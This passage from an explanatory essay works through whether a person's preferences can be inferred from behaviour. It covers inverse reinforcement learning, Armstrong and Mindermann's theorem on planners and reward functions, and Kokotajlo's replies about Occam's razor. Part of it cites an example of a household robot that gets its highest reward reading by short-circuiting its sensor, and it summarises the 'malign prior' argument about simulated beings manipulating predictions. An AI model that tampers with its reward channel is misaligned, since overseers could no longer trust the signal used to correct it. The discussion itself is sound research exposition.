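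Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and β, and the person chooses as in Rust's model. They proved that the observer can assign any value v(s) to each situation, and that exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

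Setting every v to zero gives the logarithm estimator when β = 1. With three situations and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find, but the policy provides only three independent numbers, because in each situation the probability of one action fixes the other. This leaves three numbers free, one for each situation. For ideal choosers in a single environment, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

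### What further observation can settle

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. She may like only x, or she may also like another square, y, a little less and pass through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one of their mazes, she goes to y if x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Her choice there also shows something about how much she likes each square.

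They then imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first finds the person's best and worst situations through a knockout tournament, in which the person chooses between staying in one situation and moving to another. For each remaining situation, the person chooses between having it for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. Because one experiment can test many situations at once, the number of experiments needed grows very slowly with the number of situations. For 1,000 situations, it takes about ten experiments to find the best, ten to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within a hundredth of the distance between the best and the worst.

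Amin and Singh accept that no experimenter has this much control over a person's life. They also tested a more limited case in which the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 units to the simulated person, five were worth 1 unit each and the rest were worth nothing. On average, even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 units.

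Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough if the person is noisily rational and the observer knows β. Suppose the counter serves the free coffee only on Fridays, and the shopper buys the doughnut 88 per cent of the time on Fridays and 55 per cent on other days. On Fridays both lunches have the same consequences, so she must enjoy the doughnut 2 units more. On other days its advantage is only 0.2, so the drowsiness reduces it by 1.8. Dividing by γ = 0.9 gives a drowsy afternoon a value of −2. These values are unique up to an added constant. Amin and Singh's many experiments leave the scale undetermined too, because Amin and Singh assume a person who never errs.

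An observer can also separate the taste from the drowsiness by comparing two people with different discount factors instead of two environments. A colleague who shares the shopper's tastes but has γ = 0.5 would give the doughnut an advantage of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and would buy it 73 per cent of the time. But the observer has to know both discount factors and that the two people's tastes are the same. If the discount factors were really 0.6 and 0.2, the same purchases would imply that both people enjoy the doughnut only 1.4 units more.

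*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) also found, in a simple test with two simulated experts, that some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour whatever pair of discount factors the program assumed. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper also shows that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors along with the rewards.

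These results assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in these probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated rewards if the two cases are too similar. If the colleague's discount factor were 0.85 instead of 0.5, she would buy the doughnut 57 per cent of the time, only two percentage points more than the shopper. An error of one percentage point in either figure would then change the estimated penalty for a drowsy afternoon by about 0.8 units, or 40 per cent.

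A deadline can help too. If the shopper has the afternoon off on the last day of her contract, her lunch that day shows her taste without the effect of a drowsy afternoon at work. Cao and colleagues proved that observing how choices change as a deadline approaches can identify rewards that stay the same over time, provided that the person's actions have sufficiently varied effects and the observer knows the value of the final outcome. The proof doesn't apply to a nurse who strictly alternates day and night shifts. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 units to every day shift and taking 10 from every night shift would leave her behaviour unchanged.

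Economists often have data from only one environment, so they assume they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action. The assumption leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent probabilities in the policy, so the equations have a single solution. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read novels in paid instalments. A reader can always stop, and Lee and colleagues assumed that stopping has a reward of zero and no further consequences. This let them separate the pleasure of a chapter from the wish to know what happens later.

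A wrong anchor does not make a model fit the observed choices any worse. Suppose an economist assumes that skipping lunch is worth 0 to the shopper every day, but on gym days it is really worth −3. The model would still match her choices, but it would overvalue everything she does on gym days by 3 units. It would therefore overestimate how likely she is to accept a new arrangement that gave her more gym days.

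Some predictions hold despite the ambiguity. If the price of doughnuts rises and the observer knows that this lowers her reward from buying one by 1 unit, every reshaped version of her rewards predicts the same new behaviour, because the potentials still cancel. Predictions about a change in where actions lead are riskier. Rawat and Rust quote economists who take such results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", and also cite a 2022 proof that behaviour observed in sufficiently different environments can support predictions about a new one, even when it does not fully identify the rewards.

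Even with unlimited data, what researchers can infer also depends on how they assume rewards affect choices. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied people who compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. Most researchers had assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues instead proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions come closer to the best possible.

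Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first car, which has not hit anything yet, but regret favours the second. If people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons provably identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people compare sums of rewards, even unlimited comparisons can fail to identify one, for instance when the length of a task can vary. The regret model also predicted real people's answers better. An observer who is wrong about how people compare clips could therefore infer the wrong preferences even from a perfect set of answers.

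### When the observer does not know how she chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two. It arises when the observer does not know how the person's preferences lead to her choices. Their Theorem 1 concerns the observer described earlier, who already knows the person's whole policy. It has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
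- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, so p(R) = π for any R. For the second part, if p can produce π, then by definition p(R) = π for at least one reward function R.

The shopper's reward function could therefore give 100 to salad and −100 to doughnuts, with a planner that makes her buy a doughnut anyway. Amin and Singh's experiments can't rule this out, because whatever gambles and mazes an experimenter offers her, any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs exactly the choices she makes.

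The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, depends on allowing any planner, including one under which a person's wants have no effect on her behaviour. Few people would take that planner seriously, but only a low prior can count against it, because it fits the observed choices perfectly. It gives a probability of 1 to a shopper choosing doughnuts twenty times in a row, compared with 0.08 if she is noisily rational and prefers them by 2 units.

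In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given the reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. This quantity has no value until the observer assigns prior probabilities P(p) to the planners. The calculation with the gym bag avoided the problem by giving one noisily rational planner all the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result with David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. Here the policy is a fact about what the person does, and the reward function is a standard for what she ought to have done.

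### A bound on how well any system can do

A system that cannot tell which reward function is right might still look for a safe policy, one that does fairly well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show the limits of this. Whatever policy π the system follows,

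max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π if R is the true reward function. So for every policy there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the maximum across all policies and reward functions.

Suppose a system has to order ten lunches for the shopper. Under one reward function a doughnut is worth 1 and a salad 0, and under another the values are swapped. If the system orders doughnuts on x days and salads on the rest, its total reward is x under the first function and 10 − x under the second. The best possible total is 10 under either function, so the regrets are 10 − x and x. They add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. The largest possible regret is 10, from ordering the wrong lunch every day. Ordering five of each gives a regret of 5 under both functions, so the system can reach the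 bound but cannot do better.

Everitt and colleagues' general proof uses the same pairing. With rewards between 0 and 1, each reward function R has a mirror image 1 − R, and any policy's totals on the two over t steps add up to t. If M is the highest possible total on R and m the lowest, the highest possible total on 1 − R is t − m. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the largest possible regret on R, choosing the R that maximises it gives the bound.

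Everitt and colleagues studied programs whose reward signal might be false. In one example, a household robot gets its highest reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any reading could be false in any way, the robot cannot determine whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly distorted signal.

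The bound assumes that every reward function is possible and that the evidence cannot distinguish a reward function from its mirror image. It also applies only to worst-case regret. If the observer is 99 per cent sure that the shopper likes doughnuts, ordering ten has an expected regret of 0.1, although the worst case is still 10. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because it allows any relation between the signal and the truth. All their positive results assume a limit on how much of the signal can be false. The corresponding step for a system that learns from behaviour is to limit which planners a person might have.

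### A shopper who gives in

The problem also arises with realistic planners. Suppose the observer with the gym-bag prior adds a fourth hypothesis, in which the shopper prefers the salad by 2 units but the smell of frying tempts her so strongly that she buys a doughnut with probability 0.88. That is the same probability as if she preferred doughnuts by 2 units. The observer gives the new hypothesis a prior of 0.1 and lowers the prior of the untempted salad lover from 0.5 to 0.4.

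| Doughnuts bought | Prefers doughnut (+2) | Indifferent (0) | Prefers salad (−2) | Prefers salad but tempted | Ratio of +2 to tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 0.33 | 2 |

Each doughnut she buys multiplies the odds between the doughnut-lover and tempted-salad-lover hypotheses by 0.88/0.88, which is 1. Each salad multiplies them by 0.12/0.12, which is also 1. The observer becomes almost certain that one of these two hypotheses is right, but the odds between them stay at their prior value of 2.

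In the earlier example, two observers with different priors almost agreed after ten lunches, but here more lunches cannot bring the observers into agreement. Suppose a second observer considers temptation more common, and starts with 0.3 for the tempted shopper and 0.2 for the doughnut lover. After many lunches, the first observer's probabilities approach 2/3 for the doughnut lover and 1/3 for the tempted shopper, while the second's approach 0.4 and 0.6. Both observers then forecast the same purchases. But the first expects a doughnut to be worth 0.67 units more to the shopper than a salad, and the second expects it to be worth 0.4 units less, so they would order different lunches for her however many more purchases they saw.

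The value of asking her also stops falling. With three hypotheses, a truthful answer was worth only 0.01 units after three doughnuts. For the first observer, it is now worth 0.57 units after three and 0.66 after ten, which is more than before she had bought anything.

We could also watch her on a day when the fryer is off. If she buys a salad then, the plain doughnut hypothesis becomes less likely, but she may love doughnuts only when they are hot and know from the smell that a fresh batch is ready. Like the temptation hypothesis, this hypothesis predicts a doughnut when the fryer is on and a salad when it is off. A friend who accepted the hot doughnut hypothesis would tell her when the next batch was due, whereas one who accepted the temptation hypothesis would suggest another café. More experiments might distinguish these two hypotheses, but by Theorem 1, some combination of a reward function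 that favours salad and a suitable planner will match her behaviour in all of them.

### Alice's hand of poker

Beliefs, like temptation, can hide a person's preferences. In *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong describes a case that Xavier O'Rourke devised. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a round of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has played the whole hand with great confidence and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can only call or fold.

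She may think Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want to win as much money as possible, or she may want to go home with Bob and so want to lose to him, because she thinks winning will put him in a good mood.

| | Alice thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Alice thinks Bob's hand is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | call | fold |
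| Alice wants Bob | fold | call |

If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose. Her call rules out two combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't rule out any single belief or desire.

The conclusion an observer should draw about her desires therefore depends on what the observer already assumes about her beliefs. Suppose the observer is 90 per cent sure that she wants money. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to believe Bob's hand is weaker or stronger than hers, the probability that she wants money stays at 90 per cent whether she calls or folds. If the observer is 80 per cent sure that she thinks Bob's hand is weaker, that probability rises to 97 per cent when she calls and drops to 69 per cent when she folds.

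Armstrong doubts that watching her longer would settle the matter. If she played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may have thought Bob would rather beat a worthy opponent. If she leaves with Bob, he may be her second choice. Asking her may not work either, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker and attraction.

Armstrong considers the objection that the example is too narrow and that a wider range of actions would reveal what Alice wants. He replies that the observer would then have to consider a wider range of possible beliefs and motives too. For instance, Alice might raise to trick Bob into folding, but the observer would also need to know how she expects Bob to react.

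In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes much of the objection. To find out what Alice wants, we would look at how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. We would interpret this evidence using what we already assume about how people in love and people who want money behave. An agent could want only Bob and yet act in every situation like someone who wants only money. Armstrong argues that we reject this agent because it does not fit our idea of a human being, not because of anything it does.

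### Same predictions, different actions

In science, hypotheses that make identical predictions rarely cause trouble. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong jokingly proposes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could change the odds between the two theories, but anyone calculating an orbit would get the same answer from both.

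Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions, in which case no observation will change their relative probability. But a system may act quite differently depending on which account it uses. One commenter gave the example of a person who drinks coffee every day. If the person would rather drink less but cannot wake up without it, the system should help them cut down.

The commenter then considered someone who has never taken heroin. If this person tried it, they would be happy and would behave as if they wanted more. A system could therefore conclude that they want heroin and have so far avoided it by mistake. With a suitable model of the person's mistakes, this account predicts their behaviour as well as the ordinary account that they don't want heroin.

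Almost everyone would reject the heroin account, but their reason would be a view about which behaviour is a mistake, and that view can't be inferred from the behaviour itself. Physicists can dismiss the angels because adding them complicates the theory without improving it. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would also rule out the heroin account.

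## Does favouring the simplest explanation pick out the right preferences?

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether favouring short explanations, which counts against the invisible angels, would also rule out strange accounts of what a person wants. They used the most general version of Occam's razor they knew of and concluded that it would not. They proved part of this and argued informally for the rest, and most critics have focused on the informal part.

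### Simplicity as the length of a program

The length of an explanation can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) gives the usual definition. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length of the shortest program in that language that outputs x. A record of a thousand doughnuts has a low complexity, because a short program can print "doughnut" a thousand times. If the shopper had tossed a coin every day to choose between doughnut and salad, the shortest program would almost certainly be about as long as the record itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record.

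In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives each hypothesis h a weight of about 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest description of h. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less probable. The observer then applies Bayes' rule as usual.

In an example adapted from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), an unknown rule assigns one of 19 values to each number from 0 to 18. We have seen it return 1 for 1, 2 for 2 and so on up to 18, and have to guess what it returns for 0. If every possible rule had the same prior probability, all 19 answers would still be equally likely. Most people would guess 0 because "return the number itself" is a short rule, and a simplicity prior favours the same answer.

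Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the mathematical guarantee behind the method. The observer forecasts with a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. The probability that this mixture gives to any record of events is a sum that includes the true hypothesis's weight times the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the record, so it is at least as large as that product. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^−30, the probability the observer gives to the record is at most 2^30 times smaller than the probability given by someone who knew the truth from the start. That limit applies to the whole record, however many lunches it contains, so the average disadvantage per lunch shrinks towards nothing as the record grows.

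Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers generally avoid no-free-lunch results by adopting a simplicity prior. They cite *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), which is about finding a function's best value. One might expect a simplicity prior to work for inferring preferences too.

Sterkenburg doubts the remedy itself, because the guarantee holds for any list of hypotheses with any positive weights. He thinks the observer's success comes from including every computable hypothesis and that the preference for short ones may contribute nothing. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and any program that can run will fail on some predictable pattern. For example, a shopper could run the program each morning and buy whichever of two lunches it rates as no more likely than the other. Her purchases would then follow a computable rule that the program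 never learns.

The more important limit here is that the guarantee covers only forecasts. Two decompositions of the same policy give the same lunch forecasts, so an observer could believe either one and still forecast with the guaranteed accuracy.

### The choice of language

The complexity of a hypothesis depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator (the invariance theorem). This limit depends on the pair of languages and can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, we can choose two languages that give any ratio between the sequence's probabilities in the two languages.

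When hypotheses make different predictions, the evidence can overcome a poor choice of language. If a language makes "she prefers doughnuts by 2 units" 30 bits longer than "she prefers salad by 2 units", the doughnut hypothesis starts at a disadvantage of about a billion to one. Each doughnut she buys multiplies its odds by about 7.4, so eleven doughnuts are enough to overcome the disadvantage. But two decompositions of the same policy predict the same purchases, so no purchase changes the odds between them, and a disadvantage of 30 bits is permanent.

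Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their claim is false in some languages. A language could use the single symbol "0" for the reasonable decomposition and require a very long program for every other one, but designing it would require already knowing which decomposition is reasonable. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, and admit that researchers have long disagreed about which languages those are.

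### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three decompositions that reproduce a person's policy exactly but give no sensible account of what the person wants. The table shows how they apply to the shopper.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway |
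| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Her only wish is to do exactly what she does, and she never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She hates whatever she does and errs every time |

The anti-greedy decomposition reverses both the planner and the reward function of the greedy one. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. Reversing the reward function as well cancels this change, so −p(−R) = p(R) and both decompositions give the same behaviour.

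These decompositions are easy to build from any planner and reward function that fit the shopper's behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. In the indifferent decomposition, the planner ignores its input and returns this policy, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the greedy one, the reward function rewards only the action the policy prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. Each step in building them takes a line or two of code in an ordinary programming language.

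Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions and the double reversal each add at most c bits. Their Proposition 7 states that in such a language the three degenerate decompositions are among the simplest that fit the policy. This follows because converting the simplest decomposition that fits into any of the three adds at most c bits. If the simplest takes 1,000 bits and c is 20, each degenerate decomposition takes at most 1,020, so all three are within 20 bits of the minimum.

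Proposition 7 shows that a reasonable decomposition would have to be at or very near the minimum complexity to compete with a degenerate one. It does not show that an observer would believe a degenerate decomposition, because one within 20 bits of the minimum can still be about a million times less probable than the simplest.

### Reversing what she wants

Proposition 8 covers only the double reversal. If a planner and reward function fit the shopper's policy, their reversed versions also fit, and the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits. This follows directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language, in which the reversal adds at most c bits.

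A program that describes the shopper might contain the instructions "doughnut 3, salad 1, choose the larger number". A program with the instructions "doughnut 1, salad 3, choose the smaller number" would be exactly as long. Both programs describe someone who buys doughnuts every day. Under the second program's reward function, she prefers salad but reliably picks the wrong lunch, so a system that acted on this reward function would bring her salad.

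If a decomposition and its reversal were equally probable, their rewards, R and −R, would average to zero for every outcome. Ramachandran and Amir's rule of acting on the average reward function would then rank all actions equally. Every decomposition has a reversal, including the one that a wise friend of the shopper would endorse, so the problem remains even if the friend's decomposition is one of the simplest.

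Proposition 8 does not establish which version is shorter. One language might need a few extra symbols to express "choose the smaller number", which would favour the natural reading by a factor of ten or a hundred. But another language might treat minimising as the default, as many engineering problems do. The odds that a person wants something rather than hates it would then depend on a notational convention.

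### Is the reasonable decomposition longer?

The rest of the case is Conjecture 9, which states that in a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann do not try to prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable". They give three arguments for it.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how much detail a reasonable decomposition contains. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A decomposition that treats anchoring as a bias has to specify how strong it is for each person and each kind of purchase, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People find it easy to judge each other's mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to other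 social skills that feel simple and have proved very hard to program.

They then argue that the policy lacks much of this detail. They cite a 1984 study which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Within one culture, people disagree about which choice is rational in some pairs of gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect how people assess their own values. A decomposition therefore depends partly on the person who makes it, as well as on the person it describes.

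Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann say this is evidence that the task is difficult, but not proof.

An earlier draft tried to be more formal, with a theorem that assumed the pattern of a person's mistakes was complex even for someone who knew the policy. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify. The reviewer also asked how large the constant c could be, since the number of programs within c bits of the minimum grows exponentially with c. After reading a response, the reviewer found the explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture.

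The disagreement between cultures is the most persuasive of the three arguments. If Americans and Indians disagree about which parts of the same behaviour reflect wants and which are mistakes, their explanations cannot both be the single shortest one. At least one group must be relying on information that the razor does not supply. Someone who trusts the razor could reply that one group is wrong, but would then have to explain why the length of a program should settle what counts as a mistake.

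### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a reply that Occam's razor might be enough after all. He accepted that the degenerate decompositions are at most slightly more complex than the simplest way of generating the policy. But he disputed the inference that because the reasonable decomposition is complex, it must be more complex than the alternatives.

A person's policy is very complex because a human brain produces it. Kokotajlo asked readers to suppose that the shortest program for the shopper's policy works by applying her real planner to her real reward function. Every degenerate decomposition contains her policy, so its shortest program would also have to contain her real planner and reward function, plus a few lines to disguise them. The razor would then favour the reasonable decomposition, by about a thousand to one if the disguise took ten bits. Kokotajlo called this supposition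 the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He did not believe it, but he argued that nothing in the paper counted strongly against it.

He answered each of the three arguments. The amount of detail in a reasonable decomposition is irrelevant if the policy needs the same detail. The failure of philosophers and economists proves little, since physicists have not finished either and most people still trust simplicity in physics. And a description can contain more information than the thing it describes without being longer. For instance, "20 digits of 9's" is shorter than the number it stands for, though it also contains the spelling of "digits".

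Kokotajlo also gave an example in which the razor seems to match ordinary judgement. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, in public, and to ineffective charities. One could suppose that he does care and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants people to think he cares. Many people would draw that conclusion, perhaps because it is simpler. However, a person would ordinarily consider both of these hypotheses, and to rule out degenerate decompositions the razor must also reject hypotheses that no person would consider.

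### The information argument

Armstrong replied in the discussion that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, or even their full policy. To find them, an observer must therefore add information in the form of normative assumptions. Armstrong also published this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*.

Armstrong's evidence is the record of mistakes that each decomposition implies. A planner and a reward function together determine how much the person loses in each situation compared with the best possible choice. This loss is zero everywhere under the indifferent and greedy decompositions, and the same at every step under the anti-greedy one. A reasonable decomposition gives a complicated record, in which paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake and paying more for better chocolate isn't. A program that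 generates both the policy and this record should be longer than one that generates the policy alone. Armstrong compared the programs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture plus a second, partly unrelated one has to be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because the second picture makes the file larger only if it is partly unrelated to the first. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the record of mistakes follows from the planner and reward function that already generate the policy, so it adds nothing to the length.

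A standard identity in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity shows exactly where they disagree. Up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

Here π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the length of the shortest program that finds the planner and reward function given π*. If the shortest program for the shopper's behaviour is visibly divided into what she wants and how she pursues it, the last term is close to zero and Kokotajlo's hypothesis holds. If the reasonable division takes 50 bits beyond the policy and the indifferent decomposition takes only 10, the razor favours the indifferent decomposition by about a trillion to one.

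Armstrong agreed that a simple way of getting the record of mistakes from the policy might exist, but said that nobody has found one and that no elementary operation on a policy produces anything like that record. This is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody has the shortest program for a human policy or any way of finding it. Kokotajlo seems to be right on the narrow point that the published arguments do not establish Conjecture 9. They show that a reasonable decomposition is complex and that human judges vary, but the size of the last term remains unknown.

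The double reversal does not depend on that term. Even if the shortest program for the shopper contains her real planner and reward function, the reversed pair takes about the same number of bits, so which pair is shorter depends on a few symbols of notation. Kokotajlo answered that any theory can be altered in a similar way, by reversing one part and adding a second change that cancels the first, and nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless. Armstrong replied that the razor does work elsewhere, which suggests that preferences are different.

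### Laws, initial conditions and planners

Kokotajlo's broader objection was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that the whole history E then happens. Or the initial conditions could be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating E. Kokotajlo argued that if such pairs prevent us from using simplicity to infer preferences, they should also prevent us from using it in physics.

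A physicist who only wanted to predict events would not care which of these pairs was correct, since they all generate the same history. Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, for example if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. In the theory with a void and a single law, the law produces the same history whatever the initial conditions are. A system that relied on this theory would conclude that posting the codes would have been safe.

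Armstrong replied that physicists' work corresponds to finding the policy, which already covers what the person would do in situations that never arise. Dividing the policy into preferences and mistakes is a further step. Unlimited data would let an ideal physicist answer every question in physics, but an observer with unlimited data about the shopper would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes.

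A commenter identified a more specific difference. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different conditions. A law that merely lists what happens has to list every example, which makes it very long unless it indirectly includes the real laws. By contrast, a planner acts on a reward function, and we see the shopper's planner act only on hers, never on that of someone who hated doughnuts.

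*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers two explanations of why simple models succeed in general. The world may be simple in the relevant way, which the paper regards as a strong metaphysical assumption, or the ways people classify things and collect data may favour simple patterns. Either might explain why a short program predicts the shopper's lunches, but neither gives much reason to expect the shortest program to separate her wishes from her errors correctly.

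### Does a person have a reward function at all?

Another commenter doubted that the shortest program would contain a reward function. If physics can answer questions about what would have happened, this is probably because the universe really runs on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions. But the commenter would be "astonished" to find that humans have some reward in their heads that they try to maximise and that drives their behaviour. If they don't, many decompositions would be about as complex as the correct one, and with N of them, the correct one would have only about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest.

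Kokotajlo answered that favouring the simplest theory is not a random choice, because people usually construct a contrived theory by modifying a plain one, so the plain one tends to be shorter. This helps only if the reasonable decomposition is the plain one, and he was not confident that it is. He expected that better theories of the brain would describe many components, with no clear line between a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a system should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thought that might depend on philosophical questions about rationality.

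For the razor to succeed, the shortest program for a person's behaviour would have to consist of a planner and a reward function, the boundary between them would have to match informed human judgement, and the language would have to favour the natural version over its reverse. Nothing in the theory of computation rules this out, so Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion is not a theorem. But meeting all three conditions would be a remarkable coincidence, and neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo expected it. Kokotajlo's reply weakens the argument for Conjecture 9 much more than the paper's conclusion.

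### Counting running time

Kokotajlo saw a further danger in the fact that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could describe the laws of a simple universe and run it for an immense time. Intelligent beings might evolve there, simulate our world, and write down the shopper's policy in flaming letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and then reads them might be a very short program for her behaviour, but it would contain nothing recognisable as her preferences.

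This is a variant of an argument that Paul Christiano made in 2016 and that Mark Xu developed in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Beings inside such a program might realise that someone was using the Solomonoff prior and choose outputs to manipulate that person's predictions. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that beings inside a computable program could not simulate someone who uses an uncomputable prior. One reply was that they would not need to, because several algorithms of very different efficiency can usually do the same job.

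The question remains open. Cole Wyeth had argued that if the prior gives weight to such beings, we should take them seriously too, and their influence is then not an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth reported being somewhat more persuaded that the danger is real. A reader remained unconvinced and noted that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument might not apply. Armstrong and Mindermann's results do not depend on the answer.

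A natural remedy is a speed prior, which penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. Kokotajlo thought this more suitable for a finite mind, since a brain has to produce its decisions quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures in an appendix. One, derived from work by Leonid Levin, is

Kt = length of planner + length of reward function + log₂(running time)

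A program that simulated a universe for 2^200 steps would get a penalty of 200 bits for its running time. The other measure adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalises slow programs far more.

Neither measure removes the degenerate decompositions. The indifferent planner runs the shopper's policy and ignores the reward function, so it takes about as long as the policy alone. The greedy planner is slower because it checks whether each available action is the one the policy prescribes. With two lunches to choose from, it runs the policy twice, which adds one bit to Kt.

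Under the measure that adds the time itself, running the policy twice could greatly increase the total. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the program for the reward function. If the function has the form "1 for whatever the policy prescribes", the planner runs the policy once and returns the answer.

Kokotajlo replied that the reasonable decomposition might be the best program once speed counts, which would make a speed prior sufficient. The indifferent decomposition would then contain the reasonable one, as before. A speed prior might exclude the flaming letters, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two sides or distinguish a planner and reward function from their reversed versions.

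Armstrong and Mindermann also reject some simpler repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity leaves the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three standard cases, but a decomposition could be indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, which would allow the complexity to be split between planner and reward function in any proportion. Armstrong remarked in the discussion that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three standard cases. Others nearly as bad would remain, and excluding all of those would amount to specifying the reasonable decomposition by hand.

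### Simplicity with a known planner

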